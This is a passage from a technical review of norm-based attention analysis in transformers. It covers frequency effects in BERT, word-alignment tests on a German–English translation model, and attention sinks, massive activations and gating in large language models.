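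In BERT-base, the rank correlation between frequency rank and this ratio is −0.54 for the full calculation, so frequent words take a larger share of their new vectors from the context than rare words, which keep more of their own. For attention alone, the correlation is −0.39 when measured by vector lengths. It is 0.16 when measured by attention weights, which would suggest that rare words depend slightly more on context.

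Kobayashi and colleagues present this as a stronger form of their 2020 finding that BERT discounts frequent words. But the 2020 study measured how much a word can contribute to other positions, while the 2021 study measured how far other words replace its own information. In attention alone, the two are connected, because a word with a short transformed vector also contributes little to its own position. The residual connection weakens this link because it adds the word's full incoming vector. Yet the correlation is strongest, at −0.84, when the calculation includes the residual connection but not layer normalisation. Since incoming vectors have similar lengths, this probably means that frequent words receive more from their neighbours. A word can have a short transformed vector without receiving more, so the later result is a separate finding about frequency.

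The follow-up is more informative about how general such effects are because it covered BERT models of six sizes and 25 versions of BERT-base that another group had trained from different random starting points. The table gives the correlation between frequency rank and the context-mixing ratio as measured by vector lengths.

| Model | Layers | Attention alone | With residual connection | With layer normalisation too |
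|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | −0.53 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 12 | −0.39 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| 25 retrained BERT-base models (mean) | 12 | −0.23 | −0.79 | −0.36 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 0.26 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | −0.62 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

With layer normalisation included, the relation is strong in BERT-large, disappears in BERT-medium and reverses in the three smallest models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model learns to discount frequent words only if it has enough capacity. That fits the last column, but the models differ in both depth and width, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters. The column for attention alone is also less orderly, with the strongest negative correlation, −0.62, in BERT-tiny.

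Across the 25 retrained models, the full calculation gives a mean correlation of −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The original BERT-base's correlation of −0.54 is nearly two standard deviations stronger than this average, so it is a somewhat favourable example of the effect. Without layer normalisation, the retrained models' correlations are close to the original's and to each other, with a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of only 0.02.

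The choice of text matters less. On film reviews, news and a mixed collection of sentence pairs, the full calculation gave between −0.40 and −0.42 for the original BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test the frequency relation in RoBERTa, a related model, because reproducing its training data to count words was too hard.

This evidence does not directly show whether the 2020 correlation between frequency and ‖f(x)‖ would also vanish in a small BERT, but it does make it risky to treat the 0.75 found in one model as a general property of transformers.

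### Frequency or informativeness

Reducing the influence of common words is an old technique in language processing. Kobayashi et al. (2021) point out that a 1958 method for automatic summarisation already did this, and that a more recent method for representing sentences gives more frequent words less weight. In word2vec and similar systems, which assign each word a single fixed vector, the vector's length reflects the word's importance. The sum of these vectors therefore represents a sentence reasonably well, since unimportant words have little effect on it.

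BERT can't easily use the length of its token vectors in this way, because layer normalisation resets it in every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this may be why adding up BERT's vectors gives poor sentence representations. A head computes its transformed vectors after the normalisation, so their lengths can still differ between words.

Sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector, offer evidence on whether frequency or informativeness is the relevant property. Developers often improve these models with contrastive training, which teaches them to give related sentences similar vectors and unrelated sentences different ones. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, found that this training increases the influence of informative words on the sentence vector.

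Kurita and colleagues found that a word's influence, measured with the attribution methods Integrated Gradients and SHAP, was related to two measures of information across several models and datasets. One is self-information, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. It ranks words from most to least information in the same order as from rarest to most frequent, so a rank correlation can't separate self-information from frequency. The other is information gain, which depends on how the word's presence changes the distribution of the words around it.

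They also argue theoretically that, under a lower bound on the best achievable value of the contrastive training objective, the length of a word's embedding (the vector that represents the word) reflects the word's information gain. This makes informativeness a plausible reason for a model to give some words longer vectors. However, the argument is about a different training objective from BERT's, and about word embeddings rather than the transformed vectors in an attention head. It therefore supports the general idea behind the 2020 finding but does not confirm the finding itself.

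### Frequency in a model's predictions

The discount applies to input words. When a model predicts words, it needs to do something like the opposite, because common words are more often the right answer. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) traced part of this adjustment to the prediction head in BERT and GPT-2. The prediction head, which is unrelated to attention heads, is the last component of the model and turns the final vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

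The prediction head adds a learned bias vector just before it calculates the word scores. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this vector and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training data. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Removing the vector increased the gap from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2. Rare words became more probable and common words less probable. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the gap grew only from 0.14 to 0.17, so larger models seem to depend less on this vector.

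This experiment measures the effect of changing the model, which the work on transformed vectors does not do. Removing the bias from the smallest GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text, from 19.4 to 65.9. In the second-largest GPT-2, halving the bias raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9 and made the generated text slightly more varied. A similar experiment on the transformed vectors of common words would show whether their shortness affects a model's performance.

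In BERT-base, the vectors just before the bias is added are almost perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Kobayashi and colleagues infer that these vectors do not already contain the frequency adjustment. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that frequency affects the direction of token vectors inside BERT, because the measurement concerns a single direction at the very end of the network. Attention heads in any earlier layer have their own matrices and can respond to frequency along other directions.

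This study extends the work on word frequency from BERT to a generative model, GPT-2, but only for predictions. Neither it nor the other follow-ups tested whether common words also have short transformed vectors in generative models, and the answer is not clear from the training task. Common words are often easy to predict, but a preposition or an article can be the best clue to the next word, and a model that predicts from left to right may need to pass on more information about it than BERT does.

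## A test against human word alignments in translation

The BERT measurements show how much each token adds to a head's output, but not whether value-weighted attention ranks tokens better than the attention weights alone. Translation provides an outside standard for judging this. People who know German and English can mark which German word an English word translates, and one can then count how often each score picks the marked word. Kobayashi and colleagues ran this test on a German-to-English model. Earlier studies had tried it with attention weights and found the alignments noisy.

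### The model and the error rate

A translation transformer has an encoder, which turns the German sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the English sentence one token at a time. In each decoder layer, an extra step called source–target attention lets every English position attend to the German tokens. The queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder. Each German token therefore has an attention weight and a transformed vector, so the measure ‖αf(x)‖ applies unchanged.

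Kobayashi and colleagues trained their model on Europarl, 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. Its encoder and decoder each have six layers, with four heads per layer. They trained it five times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

The test set has 508 sentence pairs with human alignments. Annotators usually link two words if they are translations of each other in the context of the sentence, according to *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020). During the test, the decoder received the human translation word by word instead of its own predictions, so its English words were the ones in the annotated pairs.

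The extracted alignment links each English word to the German word with the highest score. For a whole layer, the score is either the sum of α over the heads or the layer form of ‖αf(x)‖.

The alignment error rate, which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, compares the extracted links with the human ones. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the set of extracted links, S the sure links, and P the sure and possible links together, then

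AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose the annotators mark four sure links and two possible ones, and a method extracts five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. Then |A ∩ S| is 3 and |A ∩ P| is 4, so the error rate is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. A method scores zero if it finds every sure link and extracts nothing outside P.

The German tokens include an end-of-sentence marker. If this marker has the highest score for an English word, Kobayashi and colleagues count that word as having no link. They suspect that earlier studies left the marker out of the choices, which matters for the comparison.

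### The output word and the input word

At each step, the decoder takes in one English word and predicts the next. Suppose the German sentence contains "ein Schüler", and the decoder takes in "a" and has to predict "student". Kobayashi and colleagues found that source–target attention tends to focus on "ein", the translation of the input word, in the earlier layers and on "Schüler", the translation of the output word, in the later layers.

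One can therefore find the German word aligned with "student" from the scores at either of two steps. The output setting uses the scores from the step that predicts "student". The input setting uses the scores from the next step, when "student" is the decoder's input.

The input setting is easier because the decoder already has the word. In the output setting, the decoder may be about to predict something else, such as "pupil" or a word from another part of the sentence, and its attention may reflect that prediction instead. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to recover the input and output words from the decoder's vectors. It identified more than 98% of input words from any layer, but at most 83.5% of output words.

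The easier setting is also less relevant to explaining predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that it mainly shows how closely the decoder's vector for an English word matches the encoder's vector for its German partner, and is less informative about which German words influenced the choice of the English one. They therefore used the output setting in their own analysis.

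### How much of the gain comes from vector length

The table gives Kobayashi and colleagues' error rates in percent, with the standard deviation over the five seeds where it helps the comparison.

| Method | Output setting | Input setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 29.8 ± 3.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 ± 1.4 | 25.0 ± 1.5 |
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
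| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Norms, head with the largest average norm | 87.1 | 35.5 ± 21.0 |

Value-weighted attention does better than attention weights alone in both settings, by 6.3 points in the output setting and 4.8 in the input setting. The gain in the output setting is more certain because results vary less across seeds there.

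Changing the setting from the output word to the input word lowers the error by 17.9 points for the weights and 16.4 for the norms, roughly three times as much as changing the score does. Kobayashi and colleagues correctly conclude that one can extract much clearer alignments than earlier research had reported, but most of the improvement from 47.7 to 25.0 comes from taking the alignment one step later.

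The choice of setting also affects how attention compares with other methods. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) reports error rates on this task of 28.4 for fast_align and 21.0 for GIZA++, two statistical alignment programs. In the input setting, attention is slightly worse than fast_align without the correction and slightly better with it, but still worse than GIZA++. In the output setting, attention is far worse than both programs.

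Kobayashi and colleagues also report that their method beats the gradient-based method in Ding, Xu and Koehn's *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Chen and colleagues give the gradient-based method's error as 36.4 and note that it aligns the output word, so the fair comparison is with the norm-based error of 41.4, which is worse.

Chen and colleagues got an even lower error without using vector length. Using plain attention weights in the input setting, they reached 20.9 in layer 3 of a model with the same design and training corpus. They chose the layer without human alignments, by training a second model in the opposite direction and finding the layers whose alignments agreed best. The error varied widely by layer, from 22.7 in layer 2 to 81.5 in layer 6. The input setting also had the advantage for French and Romanian, whereas Kobayashi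 and colleagues tested their correction only on German to English.

### The end-of-sentence token

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gain from norms mainly to the end-of-sentence token, which gets large attention weights but has a short transformed vector, the same pattern they had found in BERT. Alignments based on the weights alone therefore leave many English words without a link to a German word. Ranking by ‖αf(x)‖ moves the token down, so a German word can rank first.

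Ferrando and Costa-jussà confirmed this with five models of the same kind. They measured ‖v‖ rather than ‖f(x)‖, which matters little here because the vectors were almost zero. The token with the near-zero vector was the end-of-sentence marker in four models and the final full stop in the fifth. Which token has the near-zero vector evidently depends on the training run.

They also tried a simpler remedy, which was to set the weights on both of these tokens to zero and pick the largest remaining weight. Separately, they tried giving more influence to heads with a larger effect on the prediction, as measured by gradients. Their results, next to the earlier ones, are:

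| Score, best layer | Output setting | Input setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weights, with heads scaled by importance | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Weights, without the final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weights, with both changes | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| Norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Ignoring two tokens lowers the error at least as much as measuring every vector's length. The two methods differ by only 1.5 to 2.1 points, too little to be sure of with five seeds, but there is no sign that the lengths of ordinary words' vectors improve the alignments. A direct test would remove the final tokens and then compare weights with norms, but neither study reports one.

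If Chen and colleagues also left out the end-of-sentence token, that may explain part of their low error rate, but not all of it. In the output setting, their plain weights had an error of 33.3, well below the 39.3 that Ferrando and Costa-jussà got after removing the final tokens, so the models or the processing must have differed in other ways.

### A correct link to an unimportant word

A large weight on the end-of-sentence token is an error when judged against human alignments, but it may accurately reflect how the model makes its prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the final tokens get more than half the attention for 49% of prepositions and similar words, but for only 7% of numerals. A preposition often follows from the English words before it, as "for" does after "thanking", while a number has to come from the German. When the final tokens get most of the attention, source–target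 attention adds very little, and the residual connection carries forward what the decoder has already computed from the English words.

Suppose that, when predicting "for", a head gives the end-of-sentence token a weight of 0.90, "für" 0.06 and "Bericht" 0.04, and that their transformed vectors are 0.1, 5 and 5 units long. The weighted vectors are 0.09, 0.30 and 0.20 units long, so the norm-based rule correctly links "for" to "für". But the head's whole output is at most 0.59 units long. With a weight of 0.90, "für" alone would have contributed a vector 4.5 units long. The alignment test uses only the order of the scores, so it counts "für" as a success even though the German sentence has hardly affected the prediction.

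Methods that measure influence more directly don't necessarily do well on this test either. One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison hides each German word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. Its error rate is 38.1, far higher than plain weights give in the input setting. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) point out more generally in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* that a faithful explanation and a human-like alignment do not imply each other.

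In the translation experiment, value-weighted attention is better than raw weights at finding the German word that corresponds to an English one, mainly because it gives less weight to a token that corresponds to nothing. The experiment does not show whether that German word mattered to the prediction.

### Choosing a layer or head by its norm

Identifying the best layer requires the human alignments, so Kobayashi and colleagues also tried choosing the layer with the largest average ‖αf(x)‖, which needs no annotation. This gives an error of 25.0 in the input setting, the same as the best layer, but 83.0 in the output setting, twice the error of the best layer.

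They leave the reason for this contrast to future work, but their layer results suggest one. A layer's average norm is the same in both settings, so the rule picks the same layer each time. That layer appears to be layer 2, which follows the input word. In the output setting, it links each English word to the German counterpart of the previous English word. The reverse mismatch hurts alignment about as much in Chen and colleagues' model, where layers 5 and 6, which follow the output word, have errors of 80.5 and 81.5 in the input setting.

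Individual heads show the same pattern. In one of the five models, the rank correlation between a head's average norm and its error rate is −0.44 in the input setting and 0.56 in the output setting. Heads with large norms add a lot to the decoder's vectors, and in this model they happen to follow the input word. Someone who didn't already know which setting to use could not rely on the norm to find a good alignment.

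Choosing a single head is also less reliable. In the input setting, the head with the largest average norm gave error rates between 23.6 and 25.7 for four seeds, but 77.5 for the fifth. This one failure raises the average to 35.5 and accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation of 21.0.

### The same test with eight heads

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer instead of four. In the output setting, the results were similar, with a best-layer error of 49.3 for weights and 43.4 for norms. In the input setting, the error for weights rose to 38.7, with a standard deviation of 8.9, while the error for norms was 26.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Using norms instead of weights reduced the error by 12.4 points in this setting, compared with 4.8 in the four-head model.

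They suggest that the larger model has more heads that don't capture sensible alignments. This would hurt the weight-based score in particular, because every head's weights sum to 1, giving each head the same total influence on the layer's score. In the norm-based score, a head that adds only short vectors has little influence, so the correction has a second benefit besides discounting the end-of-sentence token. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results for the four-head model fit this explanation, since scaling heads by importance helped by 2.7 points in the input setting, though by only 0.1 in the output setting.

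Choosing by norm worked again in the input setting, with an error of 26.5 for the layer and 24.9 for the single head, and this time no seed failed. In the output setting, both choices failed as before, with errors of 83.7 and 87.2.

### Later alignment methods

Later work on alignment has mostly accepted the finding about short vectors without adopting the norm-based correction. *Mask-Align* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2020) cites the finding and changes the model by adding an extra position to source–target attention that can absorb unneeded weight. It then extracts links from the plain attention weights on the other positions. Together with other changes to the model and its training, this gives an error of 14.4 for German and English after combining both translation directions, compared with 17.8 for GIZA++. Without the extra position, the error is 17.6.

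Ferrando and colleagues scored each token by how close its vector lies to the layer's output. In the output setting, this method reached 38.8, compared with 41.4 for the norm baseline.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) also uses plain weights, for live speech translation. It adapts Gemma-4, a generative language model with no separate encoder, so the source text is part of the prompt. For each language pair, Fuxa and Macháček select the eight heads whose largest weights best match word alignments. The system then uses the position of the largest weight to determine whether it has received enough of the sentence to output the next word. In their diagnostic examples, 81% of the attention goes to parts of the prompt outside the source text, but the system looks for the largest weight only within the source text.

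## Attention sinks in large language models

Generative language models show the same mismatch as BERT, in a more extreme form. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the first token of a text gets 71% of the attention on average, although it is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports this average, taken over all layers, heads and positions.

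Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, stress that a token is an attention sink only if it receives heavy attention and contributes little. By that definition, BERT's [SEP] and the end-of-sentence marker in the translation models are sinks too. In generative models, the sink is usually the first token and sometimes a delimiter such as a period.

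### Which token becomes the sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight was above 0.3. In their 64-token test texts, evenly spread attention would give the first token only about 0.07. With this 0.3 threshold, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, as do 97% in Mistral 7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Some heads in a model with only 14 million parameters also have one.

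The identity of the first token hardly matters. When Gu and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens, 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink. When they repeated one token throughout, the figure fell to zero, because every position then had the same vector and attention spread over all of them.

The first position has an advantage as a sink because it is the only one that every position in a generative model can attend to. But when Gu and colleagues trained small models in which the second or third position always held the same token, the sink appeared at that position instead.

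### How short the sink's vectors are

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with the median length in the same head for five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The median ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 across models. They describe the sink's value vector as 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one, but a ratio of 0.05 means it is 20 times shorter.

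These figures are for ‖v‖, which can differ from ‖f(x)‖. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) measured ‖f(x)‖, the norm after the output matrix is applied. On a short test text in Llama 3.1 8B, the start marker's vectors were also much shorter on average than those of the other tokens, so the small ratios are unlikely to result from measuring before the output matrix.

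Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated that the correction lowers the first token's average score in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.708 for attention weights to 0.159 for value-weighted attention. If both numbers are shares of a total, a single head with these values would have a sink vector about 8% as long as the others on average, which fits the range that Mudarisov and colleagues found.

Two things make the 0.159 less certain. Cunningham and Muça Cirone don't say whether they rescaled the value-weighted scores to add up to 1. If they didn't, 0.159 is a length and can't be compared directly with 0.708. Their table also has identical rows for the 3-billion and 8-billion models, to three decimal places in all three columns. The two models differ in most of the other measurements, so one row is probably a copying error. The 1-billion model has a similar drop, from 0.632 to 0.147.

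They also report a correlation of −0.287 between the logarithm of a token's attention weight and the logarithm of its relative norm, which is the length of its transformed vector divided by the length of the layer's output. Larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors, but the relation is weak. The calculation pools all tokens, heads and layers, so it can't show how much of this tendency is due to the sink and how much to ordinary tokens. The first token supplies only about 1.5% of the pairs in their 128-token texts, but its extreme values could still affect the correlation.

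The sink can still rank first despite its short value vector. Mudarisov and colleagues used α‖v‖ to find the highest-scoring token at each position, then classified heads by which token ranked first most often. This was the sink in about 51% of the heads in Gemma 7B and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B, but in about 70% of the heads in Llama 2 7B it was neither the sink nor the current token.

A sink can still rank first when attention weights are multiplied by vector norms. A sink with a weight of 0.7 and a vector one fifth of the usual length scores as high as an ordinary token with a weight of 0.14. If the remaining 0.3 is spread over hundreds of tokens, each of them may score lower than the sink. The sink then ranks first in a head where every token contributes little, so its rank doesn't show whether the head's output is large enough to matter.

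### A harmless place for unneeded attention

The usual explanation for sinks is the no-op hypothesis from the work on BERT. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has no useful information to add, and putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector keeps the output small, as in the example with [SEP].

The triangle inequality, which states that a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, gives the upper limit for any head:

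‖yᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose the sink has weight s and a vector λ times as long as the others, which all have length C. The limit becomes

‖yᵢ‖ ≤ (λs + 1 − s) C

With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.7 on the sink limits the output to 0.37C, and a weight of 0.95 limits it to 0.145C. If the sink's vector were as long as the others (λ = 1), the limit would be C at any weight. The limit therefore guarantees a short output only if the sink has both a large weight and a short vector.

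A short output doesn't imply short vectors, because long vectors can cancel each other. The sink itself adds a little to this cancellation, since its short vector tends to point against those of the other tokens.

A head could also reduce its output by spreading its attention evenly, so that the value vectors partly cancel. How well this works depends on the angles between them. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.1 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama and Mistral, and about 0.4 in Gemma. If all vectors had the same length and all pairs had these cosines, the average of many vectors would be about 0.32 times as long as a single vector in Llama and Mistral, and about 0.63 times as long in Gemma. Putting all the attention on a sink with a ratio of 0.1 would produce a smaller output.

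Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving heads a sink that isn't part of the text. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, in which each head has one additional learned key, k*, whose value vector is fixed at zero. This adds a term to the denominator of the softmax and nothing to the numerator (leaving out the scaling factor):

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / (exp(qᵢ·k*) + Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ))

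With the additional key, the weights on the actual tokens can add up to less than 1, so a head can output almost nothing without having to use any of them as a sink. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token. In the modified model, none did, and 73% had one at the additional key. The validation loss, which measures prediction error, was almost the same (3.72 compared with 3.73).

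They then trained more models in which the additional key had a value vector with a larger norm, still fixed during training. They tried two directions for this vector, one with a single non-zero entry and one with all entries equal.

| Value vector of the additional key | Length | Heads with a sink at the additional key | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
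| One non-zero entry | 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| | 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| | 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |
| All entries equal | 1 | 69.7% | 2.2% |
| | 5 | 28.0% | 5.9% |
| | 20 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Fewer heads used the additional key as the vector got longer, and sinks returned to the first token. Because Gu and colleagues set the length themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that heads avoid putting unneeded attention on a long vector. However, the table gives ‖v‖, the length before the output matrix is applied, so a head could still make the vector harmless if its output matrix learned to map its direction to zero. This may be why many heads kept using the additional key at length 5, but it evidently did not happen often at length 20.

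### How the weight and the length develop together

The measurements in BERT could not show whether [SEP] attracted attention because its vectors were short or whether the attention made them short. Guo and colleagues analysed a small model in which short vectors attract attention and attention also makes the vectors short.

They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on artificial text made up of 64 different characters, preceded by a start marker. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after "t", "e" or a space, the next character copies the one just before that "t", "e" or space, so "at" is followed by "a".

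In the trained model, the feed-forward network handles the ordinary character pairs and the attention head does the copying. Removing the head makes the copying worse than random guessing but doesn't affect the other predictions. The head therefore isn't needed after an ordinary character. In those positions, it puts most of its weight on the start marker, which has the shortest transformed vector. Guo and colleagues call the head active after the three copying characters and dormant after the others.

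To explain how training leads to this, they analysed a simplified version of the model. After an ordinary character, the head adds the following vector to the scores of the 64 possible next characters:

(eᵃβ + Σₖ Mₖξₖeₖ) / (eᵃ + M)

Here a is the start marker's attention score before the softmax, and β is its transformed vector. Mₖ is the number of times character k has occurred, and M is the total number of characters. The vector of character k has length ξₖ and points along eₖ, which has a 1 for that character and 0 for all others.

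The feed-forward network already predicts correctly here, so the head does harm unless it changes all 64 scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the output of the final softmax. The sum over the characters generally changes the scores by different amounts, but increasing a makes this sum small relative to the denominator. Guo and colleagues prove that if β is fixed and its entries are equal, a grows roughly as half the logarithm of the training time.

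As a grows, β makes up more of the head's output, so differences between its entries do more damage, and training reduces them. If β starts out random and a is large, β ends up with nearly equal entries and about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial length. A shorter, more even vector is safer to attend to, and more attention causes training to even it out further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

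The proof covers the two changes separately. When both a and β can change, any value of a can minimize the loss, as long as β exactly offsets the characters' uneven contributions. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a large sink therefore isn't necessary in the theory, although their trained models do develop one. This may be because the counts Mₖ are constant in the theory, while in real text they vary by position and no fixed β could offset them all.

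If the softmax drives the process, replacing it with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1 should stop it. Guo and colleagues tested this prediction by retraining the small model with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model learned the task, but the start marker's attention score didn't rise and its vector didn't shrink.

Some of the same behaviour appears in large models. One head in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, so a head's sink can depend on the kind of text. During the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the transformed vectors of the start marker became steadily shorter, as in the small model. The evidence that the attention scores grew logarithmically was inconclusive.

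### Massive activations

A head in a large model has to detect the sink in any text, whatever the first token is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how this works in Llama and Qwen models. In an early layer, the feed-forward network adds large numbers to a few entries of the first token's vector. These massive activations can be thousands of times larger than normal entries. The residual connection carries them through most of the network, until a late layer cancels them.

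In these models, layer normalisation comes before attention and rescales every vector to the same length:

x = √d · h / ‖h‖

where h is the token's vector before normalisation and d is the number of entries. Suppose h has 4,096 entries, one of them equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size. After normalisation, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. Almost nothing remains of what distinguished this token from others with the same massive activation.

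The head therefore receives nearly the same vector for every sink token in every text and computes nearly the same key from it. In heads with a sink, this key points close to the direction of most queries. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B has a smaller norm than other keys but gets high scores because of its direction. By the same reasoning, each head computes nearly the same value vector for every sink token, so training only has to shorten one vector.

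In BERT, the lengths of the incoming vectors accounted for a small part of the variation in ‖f(x)‖. In these models, all incoming vectors have the same length if we treat the normalisation's learned scaling as part of f, so the sink's vector can only be short because f shrinks it more than it shrinks the others.

Sun and colleagues tested how general the pattern is by placing every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there. The first token attends only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text. They argue that this steers it towards the direction that triggers massive activations. Periods and line breaks can also develop massive activations when they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

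Massive activations are one way for a model to mark its sink, but sinks also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and counted sinks using Gu and colleagues' measure. Adding a second normalisation after each attention and feed-forward step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing layer normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised that share to 61.0%.

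### Models without sinks

The additional key in Gu and colleagues' experiment moves the sink out of the text, but the model still uses softmax. They also trained models with sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. Sun and colleagues kept the softmax and added gates, learned factors that scale the attention output up or down. A gate lets a model switch off a head directly, so the model no longer needs a token with a short vector to do this.

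The two smaller models in the table are from Gu and colleagues, and the 7-billion-parameter models are from Sun and colleagues. For sigmoid attention, the count uses weights rescaled afterward to sum to 1. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

| Model size | Design | Heads with a sink | Loss or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 (loss) |
| | Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
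| | Sigmoid, weights made to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion | Softmax | 45.1% | 3.07 (loss) |
| | Sigmoid | 2.5% | 3.10 |
| 7 billion | Softmax, no gate | 46.0% | 10.1 (perplexity) |
| | Gate for each entry, based on current representation | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| | Gate for each head, based on current representation | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| | One gate for all heads, based on current representation | 31.2% | 10.2 |
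| | Gate for each head, same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| | Gate based on position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |

Sigmoid attention removes nearly all sinks, but they return when its weights have to sum to 1, which supports the explanation that sinks arise from this constraint. Experiments with gates show that sinks serve to switch individual heads off depending on the text. A gate removes most sinks only if it can also respond to the current representation and treat heads differently. A fixed gate can permanently weaken a head but can't switch it off for one text and on for another.

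The constraint on the weights isn't enough to produce sinks, though. Sun and colleagues trained softmax models on texts of the same maximum length but calculated the loss only at positions after the first 1,024. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. When they left the first 2,048 positions out of the loss, the share fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by directing to the first token the attention that distant words would otherwise get. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite a related account, in which sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens.

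Head size also matters. With queries and keys of only 8 numbers instead of 128, 4.1% of the heads had a sink. Sun and colleagues suggest that such heads are too small to keep the sink's key separate from the others, but these models also had a higher perplexity (11.3), so they may have had few sinks because they learned less.

Sink counts use only attention weights, so they can't show whether the first token's value vectors return to a normal length once the sink is gone. Guo and colleagues' small ReLU model suggests that they would, since the first token's value vector never shrank in that model.

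Norm-based analysis also has to account for gates. If a gate multiplies a head's whole output by g, each token's contribution becomes gα‖f(x)‖. The ranking of tokens within the head stays the same, but comparisons between heads have to include g. If separate gates scale each entry of the head's average before the output matrix, a token's transformed vector and its length depend on which position is attending, and even the ranking within a head can change from one position to the next.

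## What vector length leaves out: direction, cancellation and constant offsets

The score ‖αf(x)‖ ignores a vector's direction. But a head sums its vectors, so they reinforce each other if they point the same way and cancel, at least partly, if they point in opposite ways. A long vector can therefore lengthen the output, shorten it or change its direction. Lengths also depend on the choice of origin. Softmax weights sum to 1, so adding the same constant vector to every f(x) just adds that constant to the head's output, where a bias term can subtract it. The result is the same, but the lengths are different. Either problem can change which token ranks first.

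### The signed share of each token

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how much each token supplies along the output's own direction. For a head with output o, the contribution weight of token j is

cⱼ = ⟨o, αⱼf(xⱼ)⟩ / ‖o‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The weighted vectors add up to o, so their dot products with o add up to ⟨o, o⟩, which is ‖o‖². The contribution weights of a position therefore sum to 1, like attention weights, but some of them can be negative. A token with a negative contribution weight makes the output shorter.

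A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the formula splits into three factors:

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(xⱼ))

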